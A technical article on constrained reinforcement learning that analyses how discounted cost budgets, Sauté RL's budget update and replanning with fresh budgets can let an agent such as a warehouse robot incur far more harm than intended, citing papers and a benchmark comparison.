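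*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) covers the case where reward and cost share one discount factor. Here too, there is an optimal policy that becomes fixed after some step. There is also an optimal policy that never changes with time, provided it may randomize, but such a policy may not exist when the factors differ. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives a practical algorithm for minimizing one discounted cost under a limit on another when their discount factors differ.

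### What a stationary policy can carry out

Most safe-learning methods train a stationary policy, which chooses actions from the current state by a rule that doesn't change with time. Such a policy can't stay out of the zone for 138 steps and then enter unless something in the state indicates how much time has passed. For example, if a battery drains steadily over the episode, the policy could enter when the charge is low.

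Without a clock, the best the robot can do is enter with the same probability at every step. When γ_c is 0.99, a budget of 25 allows a probability of 25%. The discounted reward is then 250, compared with 871 for the best plan, and the first 1,000 steps contain about 250 visits instead of 862. Here the restriction happens to protect people from most of the late harm. In the reverse case it adds late visits, because the best plan has none after step 25, while a stationary policy must spread the budget over the whole run and enters 2.5% of the time forever. Other problems also have a loss of reward. The 1994 paper proves that in some finite problems every stationary policy, randomized or not, falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount.

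Common training code may not find even the best stationary policy for the stated objective. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a collection of safe-learning algorithms, describes an update that scores an action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The update subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. This formula doesn't depend on the step number. The documentation lists only one discount factor, but if a designer supplied two, the update would treat every decision as if it came at step 0. With λ = 10, a visit to the zone would then be worth −9 at step 300, just as at the start, because the update would ignore the decline in cost's weight relative to reward.

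Unequal discount factors would still distort decisions whose results come later. Suppose the robot can turn into an aisle whose only exit, 300 steps away, crosses the zone, and that crossing brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. At the entrance, the discounted reward is 0.74 and the discounted, priced cost is 0.49, so turning in looks worthwhile. At the exit, where neither is discounted, the reward is 1 and the priced cost is 10, so crossing is worth −9.

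*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which treating every step as the first leads to the worst result. At each step an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is the best stationary policy and is worth 3.00, while playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20. But an agent that treats every step as the first plays forever and gets 1.00, because playing at the current step always counts for more than working at it.

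The alternative is to include in the agent's state how far the discounting has gone. Carmon shows that adding the step number to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary discounted one, with reward r − λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t c and factor γ_r. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the discount factor itself varies over time, there is likewise an optimal policy that picks one action for each state and step. Pitis proves that, under standard axioms of rational choice, an ordinary reward defined on the original states cannot in general represent a combination of objectives with different discount factors. He solves this by adding the running ratio of discount factors for each objective to the state. For cost, this ratio multiplied by λ is the effective weight on harm. Sootla and colleagues instead add the remaining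 budget to the state.

These additions let a stationary policy carry out the whole plan, including the harmful part. If cost has the smaller discount factor, a robot that knows the step number can stay out of the zone until step 138 and then enter it at every step. Without the step number, the same robot could make only a quarter of the visits.

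## How an unspent discounted budget grows

Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, gives the agent the remaining budget as an extra input at each step, so the policy can take past costs into account without a clock. It aims to keep every episode, not only the average, within the budget, so it need not divide the budget among possible futures. If the remaining budget falls below zero, the method replaces the ordinary reward with a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. But when the budget limits a discounted sum, the remaining budget grows at every step that incurs no cost, and an agent that behaves well for long enough may then cause harm at every later step.

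### The update rule

After the costs of steps 0 to t, the unspent part of a discounted budget d is

$$w_t = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t} \gamma^m c_m.$$

This number never rises. But a cost of 1 at step t uses up only γ^t of it, so the agent would have to know the step number to work out how much more harm w_t allows. Sootla and colleagues remove the need for a clock by dividing by the current weight. They track z_t = w_{t−1}/γ^t, with z_0 = d, which gives

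$$z_{t+1} = \frac{w_{t-1} - \gamma^t c_t}{\gamma^{t+1}} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The rule is the same at every step, so an ordinary learning algorithm can treat z as one more part of the state. Sootla and colleagues note that Chow and others used the same update in 2017 to limit the average cost of the worst episodes.

At a clean step, meaning one with no cost, the rule reduces to z_{t+1} = z_t/γ. With γ = 0.99, the remaining budget therefore grows by about 1% per clean step and doubles every 69 steps. Once z is negative, dividing it by γ makes it more negative, so no number of clean steps can bring it back to zero.

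The growth is correct, because z_t is exactly the discounted cost, counted afresh from step t, that the agent may still incur without breaking the original constraint. A cost at step 138 has a quarter of the weight of a cost at step 0, so an unspent allowance of 25 at the start becomes 100 by step 138. Any constraint on a discounted sum has this property, whether or not the agent observes z_t. The growth is useful for a robot that never stops working, since an undiscounted budget of 25 would eventually run out and leave no allowance afterward.

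### The same budget spent in three ways

Take the warehouse robot again, with a budget of 25, γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, and count each step in the zone as one violation. Rearranging the update shows how the remaining budget changes in a single step:

$$z_{t+1} - z_t = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The remaining budget falls when the cost exceeds (1−γ)z_t, which is 1% of the remaining budget here, and rises when the cost is smaller.

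If the robot enters the zone at step 0 and stays there, each violation subtracts 1 from the budget, while growth adds at most 0.25 per step. The budget shrinks faster and faster, and after 28 violations only 0.63 is left, which is too little for another. If the robot then leaves the zone, the 0.63 grows back to 1 in 47 clean steps, which allows one more violation at step 75. A robot that enters the zone whenever the budget allows commits 30 violations in the whole episode.

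At an average cost of 0.25 per step, the budget grows as fast as the robot spends it, so the remaining budget stays at 25. This rate allows 250 violations in 1,000 steps. For example, the robot can commit a violation at every fourth step, starting with step 3, for a discounted cost of 24.6.

The third way is to wait. The number of violations in a row that a remaining budget z can pay for is

$$n = \frac{\ln\big(1-(1-\gamma)z\big)}{\ln \gamma},$$

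rounded down, as long as z is below 1/(1−γ), or 100.

| Clean steps at the start | Remaining budget | Violations in a row it then allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 28 |
| 50 | 41.3 | 53 |
| 100 | 68.3 | 114 |
| 130 | 92.3 | 255 |
| 137 | 99.1 | 464 |
| 138 | 100.1 | no limit |

Once the remaining budget exceeds 100, it grows by more than 1 per step, so it keeps growing even while the robot is in the zone. The robot can therefore enter at step 138 and stay until the end of the episode, committing the same 862 violations as in the earlier plan. It finishes with a remaining budget of about 477, or 19 times its starting budget. A robot that never entered the zone would finish with about 579,000.

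If reward and cost share a discount factor, the robot has almost no reason to prefer one schedule to another. With a reward of 1 for each step in the zone, the discounted reward equals the discounted cost. Both are 24.5 for the schedule with 28 violations, 24.6 for the one with 250 and 25.0 for the one with 862, although the time spent in the zone differs by a factor of 30.

But the robot doesn't have to plan the wait. If its first few deliveries happen to be on the other side of the building, it reaches step 138 with a remaining budget of 100, and from then on the constraint no longer limits it. The designer would see a robot that keeps to its budget in every episode, as Sauté RL is meant to ensure, but still spends most of its shift among people.

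### How the published method and its code handle the growth

Sootla and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by setting the discount factor for cost to 1 in every Sauté run. The update is then z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t, and a budget of 25 allows 25 violations, early or late. They divide the remaining budget by its starting value and describe the ratio as always between zero and one, but with γ = 0.99 it would reach 4 after 138 steps without a violation.

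Their results are therefore evidence for undiscounted tracking. In one task, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright without spending too long near a forbidden angle. They trained five copies of each agent and tested each on 100 episodes. When combined with Sauté RL, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode. The versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in some episodes, as did CPO, which checks the budget at each policy update. On harder navigation tasks, a few Sauté episodes also exceeded the budget. The competing algorithms had a default discount factor of 0.99 for cost, so part of their disadvantage may come from discounting and not from the missing input.

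In a further test, an agent balancing a double pendulum did not receive its remaining budget as an input. It stayed far below its total budget and did its task much worse. Sootla and colleagues suggest that it was hedging because it could not tell how much of the budget it had already used. The same change did little damage in the single-pendulum task, where all test episodes began in nearly the same position and the agent had therefore used a similar amount by any given step.

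Other people who use the method may choose a smaller discount factor. The implementation in OmniSafe keeps the division by γ but first shrinks the budget to

$$d' = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

where T is the length of the episode. This is the discounted sum that results from spreading a total cost of d evenly over T steps. In the warehouse it turns 25 into 2.5. An agent that spends at a constant rate can then incur a total cost of 25, as the designer intended. One that starts violating at once gets only 2 violations in a row, and one that waits until step 367 can violate at all the remaining 633 steps. The rescaling corrects the budget for one schedule and leaves the growth as it was. The formula also divides zero by zero when γ is exactly 1, so a designer who wants the setting from the original experiments has to change the code or choose a value just below 1.

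### An experimental comparison

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) compared discounted and undiscounted budget tracking. Its algorithm gives the remaining budget to both the policy and the critics, and it penalizes only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. During training it draws a new budget between 0 and 30 for each episode, so a single trained agent can later run with any budget in that range. The standard version only subtracts each cost from the remaining budget, while a variant uses the Sauté update, which also divides by γ. Both versions discount the critic's forecast of future cost, so they differ only in how the agent tracks past cost.

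They tested both versions on 22 tasks from Safety Gymnasium, which scores the undiscounted cost of an episode. In the six velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker incur cost by moving too fast. In the 16 navigation tasks, a small robot incurs cost by entering hazardous regions or touching certain objects. The discount factor was 0.999 in the navigation tasks and 0.99 in the velocity tasks, except Swimmer, where it was 0.995. The table gives results for a budget of 25, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, with 95% confidence intervals.

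| Task | γ | Cost, discounted tracking | Cost, undiscounted tracking | Reward, discounted tracking | Reward, undiscounted tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 253 ± 92 | 21.7 ± 7.2 | 1,017 | 1,419 |
| Walker2d | 0.99 | 274 ± 211 | 25.6 ± 2.2 | 1,975 | 2,995 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 130 ± 64 | 25.3 ± 0.5 | 3,052 | 3,054 |
| Ant | 0.99 | 57 ± 25 | 24.8 ± 1.9 | 2,283 | 3,089 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.5 ± 11.1 | 6,293 | 6,362 |
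| Swimmer | 0.995 | 108 ± 69 | 24.1 ± 0.2 | 46 | 169 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.999 | 88 ± 11 | 5.0 ± 5.9 | 43.3 | 43.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.999 | 90 ± 5 | 8.1 ± 4.9 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.999 | 16.8 ± 1.9 | 12.0 ± 0.6 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.999 | 24.4 ± 1.9 | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 10.1 | 12.5 |

With discounted tracking, the average cost exceeded the budget in five of the six velocity tasks, and was about ten times the budget in Hopper and Walker2d. It stayed within the budget in 12 of the 16 navigation tasks. The other four were all Circle tasks, with costs between 84 and 90. With undiscounted tracking, the average cost was within the budget in every navigation task and never above 25.6 in the velocity tasks. The paper's main comparison shows lower costs for undiscounted tracking in some velocity tasks, such as 3.6 in Hopper and 0.3 in Walker2d. For that comparison, Moghimi and Ávila Pires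 chose the best-performing budget for each task after training, which was 5 for Hopper and 0 for Walker2d.

They give two explanations for the advantage of undiscounted tracking. The first is that the benchmark limits the undiscounted cost, so an undiscounted record shows how much of the real limit is left at any step. The second is that dividing by γ inflates early costs exponentially, so the agent has to learn how to behave over a much wider range of remaining budgets, which can make early training too hard. With γ = 0.99, a starting budget of 25 can grow to 579,000 by the end of a 1,000-step episode. An agent that starts with a budget of zero and commits one violation at the first step ends with −23,000 or less. Without the division, and with at most one violation per step, a budget that starts at 25 stays between −975 and 25.

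### How far the growth explains the result

The growth of an unspent budget is part of the first explanation, and several results fit that explanation. Over 1,000 steps without a violation, the remaining budget grows by a factor of 23,000 with γ = 0.99 but only 2.7 with γ = 0.999. In the navigation tasks, which use γ = 0.999, a discounted budget of 25 therefore allows 25 violations if they start at once, about 40 if they occur at a constant rate and 65 if they come last. With γ = 0.99, the same budget would allow 28, 250 and 862, so timing matters much less in the navigation tasks, and most navigation costs did stay low. However, the velocity and navigation tasks differ in many other ways, so the discount factor may not be the reason those costs stayed low.

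The results for other budgets are more informative, and they roughly match what the growth would produce. A budget of zero cannot grow, and with discounted tracking the average cost at that budget was 0.0 in Hopper and 0.4 in Walker2d. At a budget of 5, the average cost rose to 262 and 249, and larger budgets made little further difference. A budget of 5 needs only 160 more clean steps than a budget of 25 to reach 100, and it still allows about 700 violations in an episode. But the learning explanation also fits this pattern, because an agent that starts at zero and commits no violations sees a remaining budget of zero throughout the episode, so it doesn't have to learn to handle a wide range of remaining budgets.

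Two findings suggest that budget growth does not fully explain the violations. In the Circle tasks, a budget of 25 could grow to at most 68 over 1,000 steps, even if the agent saved all of it for the last step, so costs of 84 to 90 broke the discounted limit as well. In the velocity tasks, the extra violations brought no extra reward. An agent with a larger budget should earn at least as much reward as before if it has learned its task well, but agents in Hopper and Walker2d earned about a third less with discounted tracking. That looks more like failed training than skillful use of a loophole. Humanoid had the same γ as Hopper but no violations, so a growing budget permits harm but does not cause it by itself.

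The timing of the violations would help separate the two explanations. In Hopper, 253 violations in a row fit within a discounted budget of 25 only if they begin at step 130 or later. If they began much earlier, the agent was breaking its own constraint, and the growth of an unspent budget would not explain them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not report when the violations occurred with discounted tracking. Their only remark on timing is that the trained agents they watched in the velocity tasks tended to move too fast early on, use up their budget and then slow down. They connect this behavior to costs that closely match the budget, which occurred with undiscounted tracking but not with discounted tracking, where costs were in the hundreds. The result therefore fits the growth of an unspent budget but does not prove that the agents exploited it. The paper also leaves open whether there is a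 principled reason to prefer undiscounted tracking.

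## Why a plan made under a cost budget stops being the best plan later

The remaining budget shows how much cost an agent has already incurred. But a limit on expected cost also covers harm in futures the agent may never reach. Once chance has ruled out some of those futures, the plan that was best at the start may no longer be the best, even if the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

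A problem is time-consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start always stays optimal later. Chow and Pavone (2015) describe a test for this in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. The agent solves the problem at step 0, which gives it a decision rule for every later step. It then solves the problem again at each later step, from whatever state it has reached. The problem passes if the original rules are still optimal each time.

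The test is closely related to Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, after the first step of an optimal plan, the rest of the plan is optimal for the state the agent has reached. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe the principle as almost an axiom of the theory. Bootstrapping depends on the principle, because a critic's estimate for the next state can stand in for everything that follows only if the best continuation depends on that state alone.

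A discounted problem without constraints satisfies the principle. At any step t, the total reward splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_k \;=\; \sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k \;+\; \gamma^t\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

By step t, the earlier part of the plan is already settled. Suppose the plan reaches some state y at step t with probability p, and a different continuation from y would be worth 5 more. Switching to it would raise the expected value of the whole plan by 5pγ^t, where γ is the discount factor, and change nothing in the other branches, so the original plan was not optimal. This argument holds only if the discount weights shrink by the same proportion at every step. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1956 that consistency requires this. Combining reward and cost with two different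 discount factors can therefore cause inconsistency even without a budget.

A budget on expected cost breaks the argument in another way. The better continuation at y may have a higher cost, and the agent can then choose it only by reducing cost in other branches. Because the branches share one budget, the best choice in one depends on what would have happened in the others.

### An example with long-run averages

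The standard example comes from Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Its constraint limits how often the process visits certain bad states in the long run. Chong and colleagues present the example with the following numbers.

From the starting state x, the process enters, with probability 0.5, a group of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent makes its only decision. If the agent takes the cautious action, the process earns 10 per step and spends 5% of its time in bad states. If it takes the profitable action, the process earns 20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

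From x, the cautious action gives a frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit. The profitable action gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds it. Even a small probability of choosing the profitable action would exceed the limit, so the cautious action is the only one allowed. But an agent that starts at y under the same limit of 0.125 may choose the profitable action, whose frequency there is only 0.1, and earn twice as much. The best plan from x is therefore no longer the best plan at y.

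The difference comes from the unlucky branch. If the agent reaches y with probability p, and the other branches have an expected cost of C, the original limit d leaves y an allowance of

$$w = \frac{d-(1-p)\,C}{p}.$$

Here w is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, less than half the 0.125 allowed in a new problem starting at y. In general, w is smaller than d if the other branches cost more than d, and larger if they cost less.

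The example depends on the process getting stuck in separate groups of states. If it could always move between these groups, the long-run average would be the same from every starting point, and arriving at y would not rule anything out. A discounted sum would usually still depend on where the agent starts, because it gives the most weight to the first steps.

### A discounted version

Suppose γ = 0.9, the budget is 1 and the agent starts at x, where it incurs no cost. At the next step, it faces an unavoidable cost of 1.6 with probability 0.5. Otherwise it reaches y, where it can either take an action with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0.8, or do nothing. The process then ends.

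If the agent always takes the act at y, its expected discounted cost from x is

$$0.9\,(0.5\times 1.6 + 0.5\times 0.8) = 1.08,$$

which exceeds the budget. If it never takes the act, the cost is 0.72 and the agent earns nothing. The best plan is mixed: at y, the agent takes the act with probability 7/9, which brings the expected cost to exactly 1. But once it has reached y, a fresh budget of 1 allows it to take the act every time, because 0.8 is less than 1. An agent that solves the problem again at y will do so, and its expected cost from the start will be 8% over budget.

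Subtracting past costs from the budget would not prevent this. The agent has incurred no cost by the time it reaches y, so the Sauté RL update would raise the budget from 1 to 1.11. The plan allowed a cost of only 0.62 at y because it reserved the rest of the budget for a cost that did not occur.

A fixed penalty per unit of cost does not cause the conflict. Chong and colleagues prove for long-run averages that, under certain conditions, the plan made at the start satisfies the same penalized form of Bellman's equation at every state it reaches. In the discounted example, the right penalty is λ = 5, which makes the act worth 4 − 5 × 0.8 = 0. The agent is then indifferent between taking and refusing the act, whether it plans from x or y, and only the budget determines how often it should take it. But if an algorithm restarts training at y with a budget of 1, the cost never exceeds 0.8, so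 the algorithm lowers λ to zero and takes the act every time.

An agent that only carries out a trained policy doesn't solve the problem again, so this inconsistency doesn't change its behavior. It matters when an agent plans during operation, when designers retrain a policy from the states that an earlier one reached, or when they test a policy from a new starting point. In such a test, behavior that was optimal within the original plan may look too cautious or may violate the limit.

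### Replanning with a fresh budget at every step

The overrun can be much larger if the agent receives a fresh budget d at every step. Each new plan must keep the discounted cost from that step onward within d. One permissible plan is to incur a cost of d immediately and none afterwards. If this is the most rewarding plan at every step, the agent incurs a cost of d, replans, incurs d again, and never reaches the harmless part of any plan. Its discounted cost from the start is

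$$d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that replans at every step with a fresh budget d can incur a total discounted cost of d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the budget, even though every plan satisfied its constraint. The total cannot be higher, because no plan within the budget can incur a cost above d in its first step. Replanning less often reduces the overrun. With a fresh budget every 100 steps, the discounted cost is at most 1.6 times d.

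In the warehouse, a budget of 25 allows the robot to spend 28 steps in a row in the forbidden zone. Suppose it plans to stay that long and then leave. After each step in the zone, it receives a fresh budget of 25 and again plans to stay for 28 steps, so it never leaves and commits a violation at every step of a 1,000-step episode. The discounted cost is 100, which is only four times the budget because a step in the zone can't cost more than 1.

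The robot behaves this way only if it has a reason to hurry. If reward has a larger discount factor than cost, the best plan is to stay out of the zone at first and enter later, as in the earlier example where the robot waited about 138 steps. A robot that replans at every step with a fresh budget keeps postponing entry, so it never commits a violation. Replanning can therefore remove harm the original plan contained, as well as add harm it ruled out.

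### When an unlikely event brings an almost unlimited allowance

In both examples so far, the original plan is stricter at y than a fresh budget would be. The opposite happens in an example that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save". A person has a small probability ε of winning the lottery. If they win, they decide whether to squander or save the money, and if they lose, they decide whether to buy a yacht. The expected frequency of being broke must not exceed 0.3.

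Chow and Pavone use a two-stage version with these numbers, in which the limit applies to the probability of bankruptcy.

| Situation | Decision | Enjoyment | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Buy the yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Don't buy it | 10 | 0.2 |

If the person doesn't buy the yacht after losing, the allowance after a win is

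$$w = \frac{0.3-(1-\varepsilon)\times 0.2}{\varepsilon} = 0.2+\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.5 the allowance is 0.4, so the person may not squander the money. At ε = 0.125 it reaches 1, so the winner may choose certain bankruptcy. At ε = 0.01 it is 10.2, higher than any probability can be. The allowance grows because a win becomes so rare that whatever follows it hardly affects the average. Chong and colleagues stress that a winner's ability to afford more has nothing to do with it.

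For ε = 0.1, squandering after a win is better than saving in both cases, which Chow and Pavone give as the optimal solution. Squandering after a win has an overall bankruptcy probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit, and an expected enjoyment of 14, compared with 12 for saving in both cases.

The result also assumes that the person can't choose at random. Buying the yacht adds 10 to enjoyment and 0.2 to risk, or 50 units of enjoyment per unit of risk. Squandering instead of saving adds only about 21 per unit of risk. If random choices are possible and ε = 0.01, the best plan is to save after a win and, after a loss, to buy the yacht with a probability of about one half. An unlikely branch gets a huge allowance only if the other branches leave part of the budget unused, or if harm brings more reward in that branch than elsewhere.

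Both conditions can easily hold for a robot. Suppose the warehouse robot has an undiscounted budget of 25 steps in the zone. Its normal work requires 24 steps there per episode, and it gains nothing by staying longer. In one episode out of a thousand, an unusual order makes the zone very profitable. The allowance for that episode is (25 − 0.999 × 24)/0.001 = 1,024 steps, so the robot may stay among people for the entire shift.

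### When replanning makes the result worse

Solving the problem again to correct such excesses can turn out worse than following a simple plan from the start. If the agent finds that its plan now breaks the limit, it switches to a safer one, but its earlier actions were only worthwhile as part of the plan it abandoned.

Osogami and Morimura show this with a trip from A to C. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise. The traveler finds out which on reaching either of two junctions, B and B′. Getting from A to either junction takes 10 minutes, and getting from B′ to B takes 5. The total travel times are as follows.

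| Route | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| A–B′–C | 70 minutes | 80 minutes (probability 0.8) or 160 minutes (0.2) |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 minutes | 125 minutes |

The traveler wants the shortest expected travel time but limits the risk of a long delay. The entropic risk measure, which is 10 ln E[e^{X/10}] for a travel time of X minutes, must not exceed 130. The exponential gives rare long delays a heavy weight.

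At A, the best plan is to go to B′, then through B if traffic is normal or straight to C if it is busy. This plan has an expected time of 71.2 minutes and a risk measure of 127.8. But if the traveler reaches B′ and finds busy traffic, the risk measure of going straight to C rises to 143.9, which is above the limit, so the traveler must go through B. A traveler who solves the problem again at B′ will take A–B′–B–C in either kind of traffic. This route always takes five minutes longer than A–B–C, which was available from the start.

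Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, obtain the same route with a limit on the variance of the travel time. They prove that a problem with an expectation as its objective is consistent if a policy that satisfies the constraint now will still satisfy it later, whatever happens in between. Budgets on expected cost do not generally have this property, because the average cost over all branches can be within the limit while the cost on one branch is above it.

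One fix is to apply the limit from the start to every state the plan may reach. In the travel example, this rules out the original plan and makes A–B–C the best route. The plan is then consistent, but its expected time rises by 48 seconds, from 71.2 to 72 minutes.

The same problem occurs with expected costs. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can't observe their state exactly. In its main example, a rover must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B, with an expected-cost budget of 5 for wheel damage. In a simplified version, the rover can choose B immediately for a reward of 10, or approach A and see whether it looks rocky, which it does half the time. Going through A has an expected cost of 8 if it looks rocky and 2 if it doesn't. The average is 5, which exactly meets the budget, so the best plan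 is to go through A whether or not it looks rocky, for an expected reward of 12.

So when the tunnel looks rocky, the rover accepts an expected cost of 8, even though it could still take B and stay within 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that replans at that point takes B, but earns less than if it had chosen B at the start.

They measured the effect on six simulated tasks with an algorithm that approximately solves the standard constrained problem. One version planned once, and the other replanned at every step, adjusting its budget for the costs so far. The table shows the share of runs in which the expected cost of the actions taken exceeded the budget.

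| Task | Violations, planned once | Violations, replanned | Reward, planned once | Reward, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 0% | 12.00 | 6.12 |
| Tiger | 75% | 14% | −1.69 | −2.98 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 51% | 78% | 10.43 | 1.68 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 41% | 18% | 11.98 | 9.64 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 36% | 20% | 10.78 | 11.17 |
| Tunnels | 50% | 31% | 1.61 | 1.22 |

Replanning reduced violations in five of the six tasks but also lowered the reward in five. In the simplified cave, it halved the reward, to well below the 10 available from choosing tunnel B at the start. In RockSample (4,4), where a rover looks for valuable rocks, it increased violations and lowered the reward. Adjusting the budget for past costs was not enough, because the cave rover has incurred no cost when it first sees that the tunnel looks rocky. An algorithm by the same team also applies the remaining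 budget at every later step. It had no violations and earned the full 10 in the simplified cave.

### Whether the constraint or the replanning is at fault

Haviv blames the form of the constraint. In his view, an agent at y should choose the profitable action, because the harm in the other branch can no longer happen. He proposes replacing the limit on the expected average with a limit on every realized path, so that the long-run frequency of bad states stays within the limit with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, a 1989 paper by Ross and Varadarajan, had already compared the two forms. The forms are equivalent for some classes of problems, but in many others they permit different policies and have different optimal policies.

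A path-wise limit is time-consistent because a plan that meets it on every path from the start also meets it on every path from a state reached later. A good outcome in one branch no longer offsets harm in another. The lottery winner may not squander the money, because that would make bankruptcy certain, which exceeds the limit of 0.3 however unlikely the win was. The agent can still respond to its situation. In another example by Chong and colleagues, a path-wise limit allows a person to buy a yacht after a win, when there is little risk of going broke, but not after a loss.

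However, no policy satisfies a path-wise limit in Haviv's example. With probability 0.5 the process enters the unlucky branch, where the frequency of bad states is 0.2 whatever the agent does, which exceeds the limit of 0.125. Chong and colleagues point out that Haviv noticed this but offered no solution. The discounted version has the same problem, since the unavoidable cost of 1.6 has a discounted value of 1.44, which exceeds the budget of 1.

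The proposal is also much stricter for a single episode than for a long-run average. Over an endless run, chance variations within one group of connected states cancel out, so the average settles at a fixed value. The total over a finite episode still varies by chance, so a limit that must hold with probability one is a limit on the worst case. In the cave, crossing rocky ground costs 10 and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. Even after the sensor reads smooth ground, tunnel A has a 20% chance of being rocky. The expected cost is 2, but a worst-case limit of 5 rules out the tunnel because the cost could be 10. Ho and colleagues therefore consider such limits too conservative when the state is uncertain.

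*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a form of path-wise limit for finite episodes and proves that the agent may need its full cost history to act optimally. Without that history, the agent must either be too cautious or risk a violation. A tiny cut in the budget can also sharply reduce the best achievable reward. For example, an action with a cost of 1 is allowed under a budget of 1 but not 0.999. If the 0.999 limit applied to expected cost instead, the agent could still take the action with a probability of 99.9%.

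Chong and colleagues first defend the original plan by proving that it remains optimal at y for a modified problem, in which the limit is 0.05 instead of 0.125. In their terms, the agent has "spent" 0.075 of the constraint on the way from x to y, and Bellman's principle does not guarantee that the problem stays the same. But they doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. Their doubt is reasonable, because the agent has caused no harm on the way to y, and the missing 0.075 belongs to a branch that it did not enter.

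Their second answer is that constraints should cover only the consequences of decisions. The agent at y cannot control whether the process enters the unlucky branch, so the limit should apply separately to the two outcomes the agent can choose between. Both have a frequency below 0.125, and the profitable action is then allowed and optimal from both x and y. The conflict disappears, but the overall frequency of bad states from x rises to 0.15.

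Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the limit protects. If 1,000 robots start at x and a regulator limits their combined emissions, the 500 robots in the unlucky branch use up part of the shared allowance. The others should keep to the cautious action, and replanning with a fresh limit would be a mistake. If the limit protects the people who work near each robot, harm elsewhere is no reason to restrict a robot at y, and harmless runs elsewhere don't make it acceptable for one robot to spend a whole shift in the forbidden zone.

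A constraint can safely leave out harm that the agent can no longer affect only if it already counted that harm at the decision that made it unavoidable. When the warehouse robot skips its recharge at step 50, it can still prevent the breakdown at step 900. Once its charge is too low to reach the charger, it can't prevent the breakdown, and a constraint limited to what the robot still controls no longer covers it. The constraint must therefore count the breakdown when the robot skips its recharge, but with γ = 0.99, harm 850 steps away has almost no weight.

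## Carrying the remaining budget forward so that plans stay consistent

The general way to fix inconsistent plans is to include the remaining budget in the state, so that the agent never replans with a fresh budget. The later problem then continues the first, so Bellman's principle applies again.

An agent can calculate its remaining budget in two ways, which enforce different constraints. It can subtract the cost it has actually incurred, or it can give each possible next state its own budget before the random transition occurs.

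### Subtracting the cost actually incurred

Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, worked out the subtraction method for a limit that must hold on every path. The state becomes a pair, the ordinary state s and the remaining budget z, which follows the update rule that Sauté RL later used. Any plan that overspends has a value of minus infinity. Written for reward, the best achievable value then satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

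$$V(s,z) = \max_a\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma_r \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V\Big(s', \frac{z-c(s,a)}{\gamma_c}\Big)\Big\}\quad\text{for } z\ge 0.$$

Reward and cost may have different discount factors. The new budget depends only on the cost the agent has just incurred, so the agent can update it without using probabilities.

Piunovskiy's example is a server that handles one customer at a time and loses anyone who arrives while it is busy. It can work faster at an extra cost per step, and the total extra cost is capped. If that cost is undiscounted, the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever there is a customer and the remaining budget covers the extra cost.

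The method suits this server because the cost of working fast is certain. Piunovskiy notes that when costs depend on chance, a limit on every path often leaves no permissible policy. This happens in the earlier discounted example, where γ is 0.9 and the budget is 1. From x, the agent moves with equal probability to an unlucky state or to y, where it may take a profitable act. Subtraction leaves a budget of 1.11 in either state, which is less than the unavoidable cost of 1.6 in the unlucky state.

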